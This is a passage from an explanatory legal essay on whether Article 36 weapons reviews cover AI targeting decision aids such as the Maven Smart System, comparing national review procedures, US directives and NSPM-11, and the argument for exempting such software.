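# Legal review of AI decision aids under the duty to vet new weapons

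## The duty to review new weapons and the AI systems it now meets

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to find out whether a new weapon would break international law before its forces use it. Lawyers call this check a weapons review. The 1977 Protocol supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and is part of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war and limits how armies may fight.

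Armed forces now also use AI software that sifts intelligence, proposes targets or suggests a plan, but does not fire weapons and leaves the decision to a person. The legal literature calls such software an AI decision-support system, or decision aid. States and scholars disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision aids and, if it does, how large a change to the software requires another review.

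The idea of vetting weapons is older than the Protocol. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles, the parties agreed to return to the subject as science improved weapons. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts that declaration and Article 36 as the only treaty references to the legal assessment of new weapons. Sweden and the United States both set up formal review procedures in 1974, before Article 36 was adopted.

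### What the text requires

The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". A state party must determine whether using the item would "in some or all circumstances" breach the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. As Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the drafters left the key terms undefined. Most later disagreements go back to that choice.

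A state must review a new weapon when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. Study begins when the state examines a possible weapon, or pays a company or university to do so, and the review at this stage can be light. Development calls for a closer review. A state that buys a finished product must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval. Adoption means entry into service, and a state that has already done the earlier reviews can keep this last one short. Buchan gives the example of surveillance software that a state develops for its police. The duty to review it starts once the state decides that the software has a military use. Commercial language models reach armies in a similar way, since their makers built them for civilian customers.

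"New" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. An item is new to a state that acquires it for the first time, however old the technology. It can also become new again if it is modified, though Buchan requires the change to be material. Cyber-defense software that guards a state's own networks would need another review if engineers altered it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone would not need one just because it was made lighter to save fuel.

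A weapon is usually understood as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. State practice extends the term to weapon systems, meaning the weapon and the components it needs to work, though states differ on which components count. Means of warfare, in a definition that Buchan adopts, are equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. A method of warfare is the planned, general way of using weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attack by drone swarm, as distinct from the tactics of a particular unit on a particular day. A decision aid injures nobody by itself, so the argument is mostly about whether it is a means or method of warfare. The classification matters in practice because the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but has no general practice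 of reviewing means and methods.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" means that a review can find a weapon unlawful in every use or only in some. Poison is always unlawful, while incendiary weapons are unlawful only in some uses. Buchan would have a reviewer approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures and vehicles with no people in or near them. A state need examine only a weapon's normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be used unlawfully.

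### How a review proceeds

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, but Lawand and Buchan describe nearly the same sequence of steps. The reviewer first asks whether the rule applies, which depends on whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare and whether it is new. This is quickly settled for a missile, but it may be the whole dispute for a decision aid, because a negative answer ends the review before anyone has looked at how the software performs.

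If the rule applies, the reviewer looks for a specific ban in the treaties that bind the state and in customary law. Such bans cover poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and, for states that have joined the relevant treaties, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. There is no such ban on software that ranks targets, so a decision aid passes this stage quickly and the outcome of the review depends on the next one.

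That stage tests the item, in its expected use, against the general rules of warfare. The Protocol forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, those likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and those that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Three further rules govern the conduct of each attack:

- Distinction requires a force to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct its attacks only at the former.
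- Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm to a minimum.

Commanders normally apply these three rules in the field, with knowledge that a lawyer at a ministry cannot have. The reviewer has the narrower task of judging whether the item will make compliance harder. For a bomb, the reviewer looks at blast radius and accuracy. A decision aid has neither, and its legal effect depends on the information it gives the commander. If it labels a bus as a troop carrier or leaves a clinic off the map, it degrades the information the commander needs to apply all three rules.

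Evidence for this stage comes from engineers and other specialists. The ICRC asks for a full technical description, the types of target the item is designed for, and data on its actual performance. Buchan doubts that this evidence can show much about modern AI. A system may have a good test record that its developers cannot explain, so its compliance with the law could be luck. If no existing rule covers the item, Lawand would also ask whether it offends the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", a formula known as the Martens clause. Buchan reads the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules and finds little state practice that supports using it as a separate standard.

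At the end of the review, the reviewing authority may approve the item, halt the project, demand design changes or restrict how forces use it, according to the ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*. Restrictions then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less reliably at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. If the vehicle has been tested in both sets of conditions, the reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist that confines its use to the first.

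### Which states owe the duty

About 175 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Iran also signed without ratifying, and Israel never signed. Article 36 therefore did not bind any of the three as treaty law when American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in 2026, in a campaign that relied heavily on a decision aid.

Customary international law could fill that gap. Its rules bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it. One argument for a customary duty to review rests on good faith. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, describes Article 36 as "not new law" but as spelling out what applying the existing limits on weapons in good faith already requires. Lawand similarly argues that because states may not use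 unlawful weapons, a responsible state has to find out which of its new ones are unlawful. The ICRC also relies on Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Another argument rests on the Protocol's large membership, which follows a related undertaking from 1868. International courts have sometimes treated very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom.

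Little state practice supports a customary duty to review new weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty countries are known to conduct reviews, which would mean that most parties to the Protocol neglect a duty they have expressly accepted. The practice of non-parties matters even more, since a party that conducts reviews may only be obeying the treaty. Among non-parties, only the United States and Israel are known to carry out reviews, and neither describes them as a customary obligation. The United States regards them as "best practice" and has stated that customary law does not require them, according to an official reply to a questionnaire quoted in the *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war center at West Point. Israel has called reviews the best instrument for ensuring that it uses only lawful means of warfare.

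That record makes it hard to argue that the full scope of Article 36 is customary law. A narrower duty has better support. Buchan accepts that the obligation to ensure respect for humanitarian law requires some review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not during study or development, and not for compliance with other branches of law such as human rights. The good-faith argument supports roughly the same duty. However, there is little state practice to prove even this narrower duty, and the United States does not accept it. American reviews rest on national policy, so the government can decide for itself whether they cover a decision aid.

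### What a decision aid does in targeting

Buchan distinguishes decision-support systems from decision-making systems, such as autonomous weapons, which can select and engage a target without further human input. The difference is easiest to see in the Maven Smart System, the American targeting platform built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to sort through drone footage with computer vision.

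CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, gives enough detail to reconstruct the steps from data collection to strike. The platform collects satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. When an operator picks a target, the system compares nearby aircraft and other strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the candidates. The operator can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same interface. A person decides at several points, but each time chooses among options that software has found, filtered or ranked.

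Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. They answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help to develop courses of action. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for these tasks. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, and that after a strike it can process the damage reports and draw up new lists within minutes.

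Labor savings explain much of the appeal of AI decision aids. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 people.

By 2026 these systems were being used in war. The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February, and CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military used Claude in the attack even though the president had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said that Maven had helped hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340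 a day. That total does not separate targets proposed by software from those analysts found in other ways. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

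*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes AI as integral to modernizing targeting work outside the United States too, in the armed forces of China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. All four countries are parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 applies to them as treaty law. Decision aids can also work on plans instead of targets. COA-GPT, a research tool that generates and compares options for army planners, was used in a large field experiment in California in July, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

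Washington is debating whether human approval remains a real safeguard at this pace. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September it may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions. Much of the worry goes back to the first day of the war, when a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base and that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. AI's role remains unclear, but the outdated map matters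 either way because a decision aid can be no more reliable than its data.

### One model, several configurations

"Maven" and "Claude" are names of products, and the thing that actually produces a recommendation is more specific. A configuration is one exact combination of the following parts:

- the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set and that shape its answers;
- the numerical precision, or how many bits the computer uses to store each of those numbers;
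- the hardware, above all the chips that do the arithmetic;
- the running software that loads the model and carries out the calculation;
- the instructions, a standing text that tells the model what its job is and what to avoid;
- the connected data, such as maps, reports and sensor feeds.

Changing any one part produces a different configuration, even if the screen looks the same to the user. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, alters the weights. An army might do it to teach a commercial model its own jargon. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller or faster hardware. Replacing the model changes every weight, and the Pentagon has set out to replace the model in Maven. After a dispute over contract terms, it ordered its vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work.

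Armies have a strong reason to run models in more than one place, because units in the field lose their connections. US special operators want the power of large data centers on disconnected front lines, according to Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026). Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) described military efforts to bring cloud-based AI to local computers. The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command already has a model called RAPID that runs on a standalone machine without internet, and an officer took it to an exercise to condense incoming information into reports for decision makers. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a language model for military tasks that runs on the user's own device and looks up passages in stored documents.

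Suppose an army runs a model with 20 billion weights on a server at headquarters, where it reads from live intelligence databases. The server stores each weight in 16 bits, so the model takes 40 gigabytes of memory. The army wants the same model on a laptop for a forward unit. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, used a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory as a realistic stand-in for field equipment. The model would still be too large for that laptop at 8 bits per weight, which takes 20 gigabytes, but it fits at 4 bits, which takes about 10. The laptop version then has less precise weights, runs on a different chip with different software for the arithmetic, and reads from a copy of the database made the day the unit left. An officer at headquarters and another in the field could ask about the same building, under the same product name, while using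 two different configurations.

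## What states publish about their reviews

Each country's procedures determine whether a lawyer ever examines the model at headquarters, the one on the laptop or neither, and few countries have described their procedures in public. In April 2024 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs and head of its disarmament office (UNODA), estimated that around 20 states conduct legal reviews of new weapons, though she said a definite count was difficult (UNODA 2024). On that estimate, at most about one in nine parties to the Protocol does what Article 36 requires.

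Experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States met in Sydney in the same month to compare how they review weapons. *Weapons* (2024), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw, quotes the meeting's report at length. The report found that the practice of reviewing weapons "remains far from universal".

Much of the public detail comes from a questionnaire that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent to governments. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) uses the replies to describe the procedures of nine countries: the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. These are the governments' own accounts of how their reviews should work, and they are now nine years old. China, Russia and Ukraine also use AI in targeting,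 but they are not in the compendium and did not take part in the Sydney meeting. They may still review weapons without saying so publicly.

### Who conducts the review

*UK Weapon Reviews*, a 2016 paper from the UK Ministry of Defence, explains how Britain carries out reviews under Article 36. Three serving military lawyers, one each from the Navy, Army and Air Force, do the work. They are based at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank outside any single service's chain of command. One lawyer follows a new technology through its development and drafts the review, and a second checks and signs it. The procurement team also reads the draft to confirm that the lawyer has understood the equipment. This should catch technical mistakes, although the team confirming the facts is also trying to buy the equipment.

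Germany reviews new weapons through a permanent Steering Group in its defense ministry. The ministry's legal directorate has led the group since 2015 and involves the policy, equipment, planning and operations staff. A 2016 regulation makes the procedure binding on the ministry and the armed forces. The Netherlands uses a commission that dates from 1978 and is chaired by the chief of defense. A working group investigates the weapon, the commission approves an opinion, and the minister of defense makes the final decision.

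In Norway, the minister of defence has overall responsibility for legal reviews of weapons under a 2003 directive. The chief of defence assesses new weapons, and a standing committee on international law advises on the difficult ones. The committee can also take up cases on its own initiative.

Australia's public documents contain less about the people involved. The Australian Department of Defence released an internal rule under freedom of information, which requires staff to consult Defence Legal, the department's lawyers, whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new or materially modified weapon, means or method. The rule leaves the details to a separate guide on legal review. The department's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires staff who put AI into a weapon system to seek legal advice as early as possible on whether it needs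 an Article 36 review, and at which stages. In *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), the government promises not to deploy any capability that forces cannot use lawfully.

The table compares these procedures with the American legal review. The entries for Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States are based on Boulanin and Verbruggen, and those for Britain and Australia are based on their governments' papers.

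| Country | Who reviews | Legal basis | Evidence | Stages | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at the doctrine center | Article 36 | Maker's and military documents, trials, live firing, computer modelling | Decision to fund, decision to buy, entry into service | Written advice, with any limits on use, or a recorded decision that no review is necessary |
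| United States (law-of-war review) | Authorized attorney in the department that buys the weapon | National policy, Directive 5000.01 | No general list | Before acquisition; each department can set the exact stage | Legal opinion, with any restrictions specific to the weapon |
| Australia | Defence Legal | Article 36 | No list in the 2026 policy, which requires test and evaluation for AI in general | Every formal decision point, and always before entry into service | No deployment if lawful use is impossible |
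| Germany | Steering Group under the legal directorate | Article 36, regulation of 2016 | Technical description, reliability, medical and environmental effects | As early as possible, in phases if the project is complex | Legal assessment that binds unless someone overrules it |
| Netherlands | Working group and commission; the minister decides | Article 36, ministerial decisions | Maker's specifications, extra tests, other governments' assessments | When a service asks to buy or introduce the item | Approval, approval with conditions, or rejection |
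| Norway | Chief of defence, with an advisory committee | Article 36, directive of 2003 | Technical and medical expertise as necessary | Usually the concept or study phase | Committee advice that the minister or chief may set aside |

### Evidence, timing and results

British reviewers ask for all relevant documents as soon as they exist, including trial results. They cite these in the footnotes of their advice so that later readers can see which facts support each legal conclusion. In Sweden, the authority that wants the weapon supplies the test results, and the reviewing delegation can ask for more if the tests do not meet scientific criteria or are hard to interpret. That power would be useful for reviewing a language model, since a vendor's benchmark score may be a poor measure of how well the model interprets a drone image of a village.

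The Dutch and German procedures differ in how they treat reliability, the evidence that matters most for a decision aid. A German review normally requires a statement of the item's reliability and of the risks that remain when forces use it as intended. Dutch reviewers do not usually treat reliability as part of an Article 36 review, though they can take the data into account. The Dutch reason that the procurement process already tests reliability closely, because soldiers' safety and tight budgets depend on it. This makes sense for a rifle, since the soldier holding it suffers most if it jams, but an unreliable decision aid may put a civilian building on a target list without causing its operator any trouble.

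States also differ on how far they rely on one another's reviews. Britain reviews equipment even if an ally already uses it, because the two countries may have different legal obligations or interpret the same one differently. The Netherlands never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful, but it can rely on another government's assessment if that government explains its reasoning or the Dutch have good experience with its reviews. Under the Dutch approach, a small country that bought an American targeting platform could avoid repeating much of the legal review, but only if the United States had conducted one, and it may never have done so for a decision aid.

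Most of these procedures are timed to ordinary weapons procurement. Britain conducts reviews when it decides to fund a capability, when it decides to buy a particular product and when the product enters service. In an emergency the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later. These milestones fit commercial AI poorly because a language model reaches the ministry as a finished product. The early reviews are meant to catch legal problems before the design is fixed, but they come too late to influence how the maker trained the model.

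Outright rejection seems to be rare. The Dutch commission has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and those conditions bind the armed forces through operating instructions or directives from the chief of defence. It also warns the requesting service early if it will reject a request, so that the service can withdraw it or propose something else. A count of formal rejections would therefore understate the commission's influence. German reviews settle the matter on legal grounds alone in only a few cases, such as when a treaty bans the weapon completely. Otherwise they supply criteria for the decision to buy, or a basis for rules on use. A reviewer of a decision aid could likewise approve the headquarters model for proposing targets but allow the laptop model only for summarizing reports.

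### Three separate processes in the United States

A new American weapon may go through a legal review, a policy review by senior officials, and test and evaluation. Only the legal review assesses whether international law permits the weapon.

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the law-of-war review rests on Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's basic rule on acquisition, which requires weapons and weapon systems to comply with domestic law, treaties and customary law. The Army, Navy and Air Force conduct reviews under their own regulations, with no central office, and an authorized attorney in the department that wants the weapon writes the opinion. If two departments buy the same weapon, each must obtain its own review, though their lawyers often share their work.

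The attorney considers three questions:

- Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury?
- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
- Does it belong to a class that the law specifically prohibits?

If the weapon passes, the attorney looks for legal restrictions on that type of weapon. The attorney may recommend training or rules of engagement but generally cannot impose them alone. Targeting questions do not usually decide the result, because whether an attack is directed at a military objective often depends on the facts of the operation.

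These questions suit a bomb better than a decision aid. A model that sometimes labels a clinic as a barracks is not designed to cause injury, and no treaty bans it. A lawyer would struggle to call it inherently indiscriminate if it is usually right. The American reviewer could reasonably leave its mistakes to the lawyers who advise commanders during operations. The reviewer may never see the model, because the services define a weapon system narrowly. But the services can choose to review software too. For example, a 2011 Air Force instruction covers cyber capabilities as well as weapons.

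The senior policy review comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive is meant to reduce the risk that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon malfunctions and attacks an unintended target. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force. Under the 2012 text, some of these systems needed approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before fielding. This review is in addition to the legal one, so officials can reject a weapon that the lawyers have found lawful.

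Test and evaluation checks whether the equipment works. A Pentagon director sets policy for operational testing, and each military department has an independent agency that plans and conducts the tests in conditions meant to resemble a real threat. The results help officials decide whether a program is ready for its next phase. Directive 3000.09 sets its own testing requirements and requires that people be able to step in if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The Pentagon regards testing as prudent military practice and generally does not do it out of a sense of legal obligation.

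General Pentagon policy does not specify what evidence the lawyer must consider, except for non-lethal weapons, where the lawyer must receive data on how they affect people. Engineers and software developers may contribute to the review when necessary. A lawyer could in principle approve a system without seeing its full test record, and the general policy does not require the tests to have used the version that troops will get.

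Suppose the Army buys a model that ranks targets for an officer to choose from. The legal review applies only if the Army counts the model as a weapon or part of a weapon system. The policy review covers certain autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and this model does not fire anything. Unless officials treat the model as part of a weapon, testing may be the only one of the three processes it goes through.

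### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. NSPM-11 does not mention legal reviews of weapons, but several of its orders affect the systems that such reviews would examine.

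The most relevant order requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A vendor that runs a model in its own cloud can usually replace the weights overnight, and its customers may notice only that the answers have changed. Under the new rule, the government should learn of a material change before it happens.

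The rule has some gaps. The memorandum defines reliability, robustness and several other terms, but not "material modification". It does not name the official who gives approval or require that official to consult a lawyer or see test results first. The rule also restricts only outsiders, so it does not apply if the Army itself quantizes a model to fit a laptop or fine-tunes it on military reports, even though the new configuration may behave differently.

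The White House's public summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), makes the rule sound broader by leaving out the memorandum's word "materially". It describes the rule as preventing any entity from disabling, degrading or modifying such a system without prior approval. The memorandum is the actual order, so a vendor could still argue that a small update needs no permission.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. Other officials had the same 90 days to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due at the same time. Within 120 days, agencies had to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, including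 ways to check that a high-security system meets requirements and ways to sustain it.

Under these orders, faster purchases from more vendors would mean more configurations to examine, but standard tests would make the configurations easier to compare. The memorandum defines robustness to include performance outside intended operating conditions, which goes beyond the normal or expected use that an Article 36 review has to cover. Lawyers outside the government may never see the methods, because the memorandum allows classified versions and calls for publication only "where appropriate".

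### The revised directive and Congress

The 90-day period for revising Directive 3000.09 ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Officials may have finished a revision without releasing it.

The planned revision has drawn attention to a document that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes as relatively obscure and now at the center of an argument over whether the government has adequate guardrails for using AI to drop bombs. A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. He warned that significantly weakening the safeguards "risks friendly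 fire and civilian harm", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. If a revision counted software that selects targets for a weapon as part of that weapon, the policy review could cover decision aids that now fall outside it.

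A U.S. Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law. AGORA summarizes another legislative provision, which would require the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The notice would have to describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its duration. The provision would help Congress track exceptions to the policy review, but members would not learn from it whether a lawyer had reviewed a decision aid.

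The Pentagon is pressing ahead with the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth proposed in the autumn. Vincent reported on 2 December that an internal memo sets near-term deadlines for establishing it (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### How much stays secret

Governments publish much more about their review procedures than about the reviews themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence says that reviews involve classified information about weapons' performance, so national security will always limit openness. American review records are classified and also contain companies' proprietary data. The office that wrote a review can normally see it, and lawyers in other departments often do. When the United States exports a system, the foreign buyer may receive some of the information.

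Several European countries restrict access to their reviews without necessarily classifying them. Belgium does not classify its reviews but shows them only to people who need to know, and the Netherlands gives its government employees access on the same terms. Germany decides case by case. Outsiders have the best chance of access in Sweden and New Zealand, where the law lets them request official documents but gives them no right to see classified ones. Sweden's delegation handles two or three reviews a year and reports annually to the government.

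The Protocol gives governments some ways to learn about other states' review procedures. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told a UN event in October 2024 that Article 84 already obliges parties to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol, according to UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024). Parties can also ask one another about their internal review procedures, according to a commentary quoted in ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. Neither route obliges a state to share its review of a particular system.

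Most other exchanges are voluntary. Britain held the first international forum on weapons reviews in 2015, with fourteen states as the main participants. Australia began a series of expert meetings in Sydney in 2023. The first refined good practices that researchers had drawn from governments' submissions on autonomous weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national practices, including reviews of AI-enabled capabilities, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The UN disarmament office has since set up an online portal where states can share their policies and experience, and Australia has contributed to it.

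These exchanges can help a ministry design a review procedure, but they don't let outsiders check whether a government reviewed a targeting platform before using it, or what its lawyers concluded. The public may not even learn that a government decided the rules do not apply. Britain writes up such decisions as "non-reviews" for the procurement team and the government's own records.

### Decision aids and software versions in the published rules

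None of the British, Norwegian, German or Dutch procedures described here mentions AI decision aids by name. The British paper comes close, listing target acquisition equipment, data links and software for processing target data among the equipment that requires legal review. A British counterpart of Maven would plainly fall under that description, even though the list predates the military use of large language models. The same paper gives a new tactical radio as an example of something that may not need review, so the British requirement does not cover everything that carries information to a commander.

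Norway's directive requires systems that support operational planning to be assessed under international law, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. On a natural reading, that includes a tool that drafts and compares courses of action, even if it never identifies a target.

Germany defines a means of warfare as an object that is not a weapon but directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities. It may also review dual-use (civilian and military) systems if their intended use clearly contributes to the conduct of warfare. A commercial language model that ranks targets could meet both tests, but officials decide case by case. The Dutch commission reviews instruments intended to cause harm or damage, and by 2017 it had reviewed only one method of warfare. It would probably not review a decision aid unless it interpreted its task more broadly.

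Australia has the newest policy, but its position is less clear. The Australian Department of Defence applies its general rules on responsible AI to every AI technology, including frontier models, and lists better operational decisions among the hoped-for benefits. But its instructions on Article 36 appear under the heading of AI in weapon systems. In its broader statement to the UN, the government promises legal review of new weapons, means and methods, "including where enabled by AI". Neither document settles whether software that only advises a commander is a means of warfare. Vincent Boulanin, who co-wrote the compendium, said at the UN event in October 2024 that the reference to means and methods could cover AI decision-support systems.

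The British paper, the Australian policy and the SIPRI compendium contain no instruction for the reviewer to record the configuration that engineers tested: the model version, the number of bits used to store each weight and the chip that ran it. NSPM-11 mentions chips and servers only in connection with security and access to computing power. States could adapt some existing requirements to fill this gap. Australia requires a clear chain of custody for AI technologies, and the official in charge must document a system's risks, limitations and controls before handing it to someone else. That record could easily include the configuration. A British reviewer already has to cite the test results behind the legal advice, but has no published instruction to note any difference between the tested and fielded versions, such as a 16-bit model at headquarters and a 4-bit one on the laptop in the field.

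## The case for leaving decision aids outside weapons review

Published review rules rarely mention decision aids. On one view, they don't need to, because lawyers should vet the missile, and the software that suggests its target should be treated like intelligence reports and staff work, which other rules already govern.

Few scholars seem to have defended this view outright. Its clearest support is American policy, which requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. The US government does not appear to have stated publicly whether decision aids need a review, so outsiders have to infer its position from its definitions.

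The closest scholarly argument concerns hacking tools. Biller and Schmitt conclude in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (2019) that cyber capabilities are neither weapons nor means of warfare, though some cyber operations can be methods of warfare. They do not discuss AI that advises commanders. Schmitt later defended two Israeli targeting systems as tools that people use to make decisions, in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), but he took no position on whether such tools need a weapons review.

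### A recommendation injures no one

Unlike a bomb, a decision aid's recommendation can't hurt anyone until one person accepts it and another orders an attack. Schmitt makes a similar distinction for cyber capabilities. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, he argues that they are not weapons because, unlike physical weapons, they do not directly cause the final effect on the target. A decision aid fails this test of direct causation even more clearly than malicious code does, because it only changes what an officer on its own side reads, while the code changes something inside the enemy's computer.

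Several people also make decisions between the software's suggestion and any attack. According to the Israeli account that Schmitt's Lieber Institute article relies on, an analyst checks each suggested building against written criteria for a military objective and can apparently open the raw intelligence behind it. At least one more senior intelligence officer then evaluates the analyst's conclusion. A planning cell that includes legal advisers decides whether and how to attack, and handles proportionality and precautions separately. Schmitt notes that an analyst could do the software's work by hand, but more slowly and less thoroughly. He had no first-hand knowledge of how Israeli forces used the tools.

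Schmitt also thinks such tools can protect civilians. Overlooked intelligence contributes to targeting errors, and software that finds it leaves analysts more time to assess the target. He even thinks a force that doesn't use these tools would arguably sometimes breach its duty to take precautions. If he is right, a slow legal review could put civilians at risk by delaying the tools' use.

However, the fact that a human makes the decision cannot be enough to exempt an item from review. Soldiers also decide when to fire their rifles, and nobody would exempt rifles. A decision aid differs from a rifle in that it helps to shape a decision rather than carry it out. This difference does not clearly favor an exemption, because a faulty aid can lead an officer to choose the wrong target, while a faulty rifle misses the target the officer chose.

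The test of direct causation is also disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records its experts' unanimous view that malware is a weapon. David Fidler, a law professor, replies to Biller and Schmitt with the example of smallpox. States condemn biological agents for all their effects and have made little of the distinction between direct and indirect ones. His analogy is weaker for decision aids, because a recommendation, unlike an infection, takes effect only if someone acts on it.

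How much protection that approval gives depends on how people behave under pressure. *Beyond the Headlines* (Lieber Institute, 2024) agrees that the Israeli system Gospel is "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system", since commanders may ignore it, but still concludes that it needs a legal review as a means of warfare. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, is hard to avoid in heavy fighting. Schmitt answers that commanders often trust their own judgment more than a machine's, though he finds reports of analysts accepting outputs unchecked "especially troubling". Neither source gives figures on how often officers reject a suggestion.

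### Definitions of weapon and weapon system

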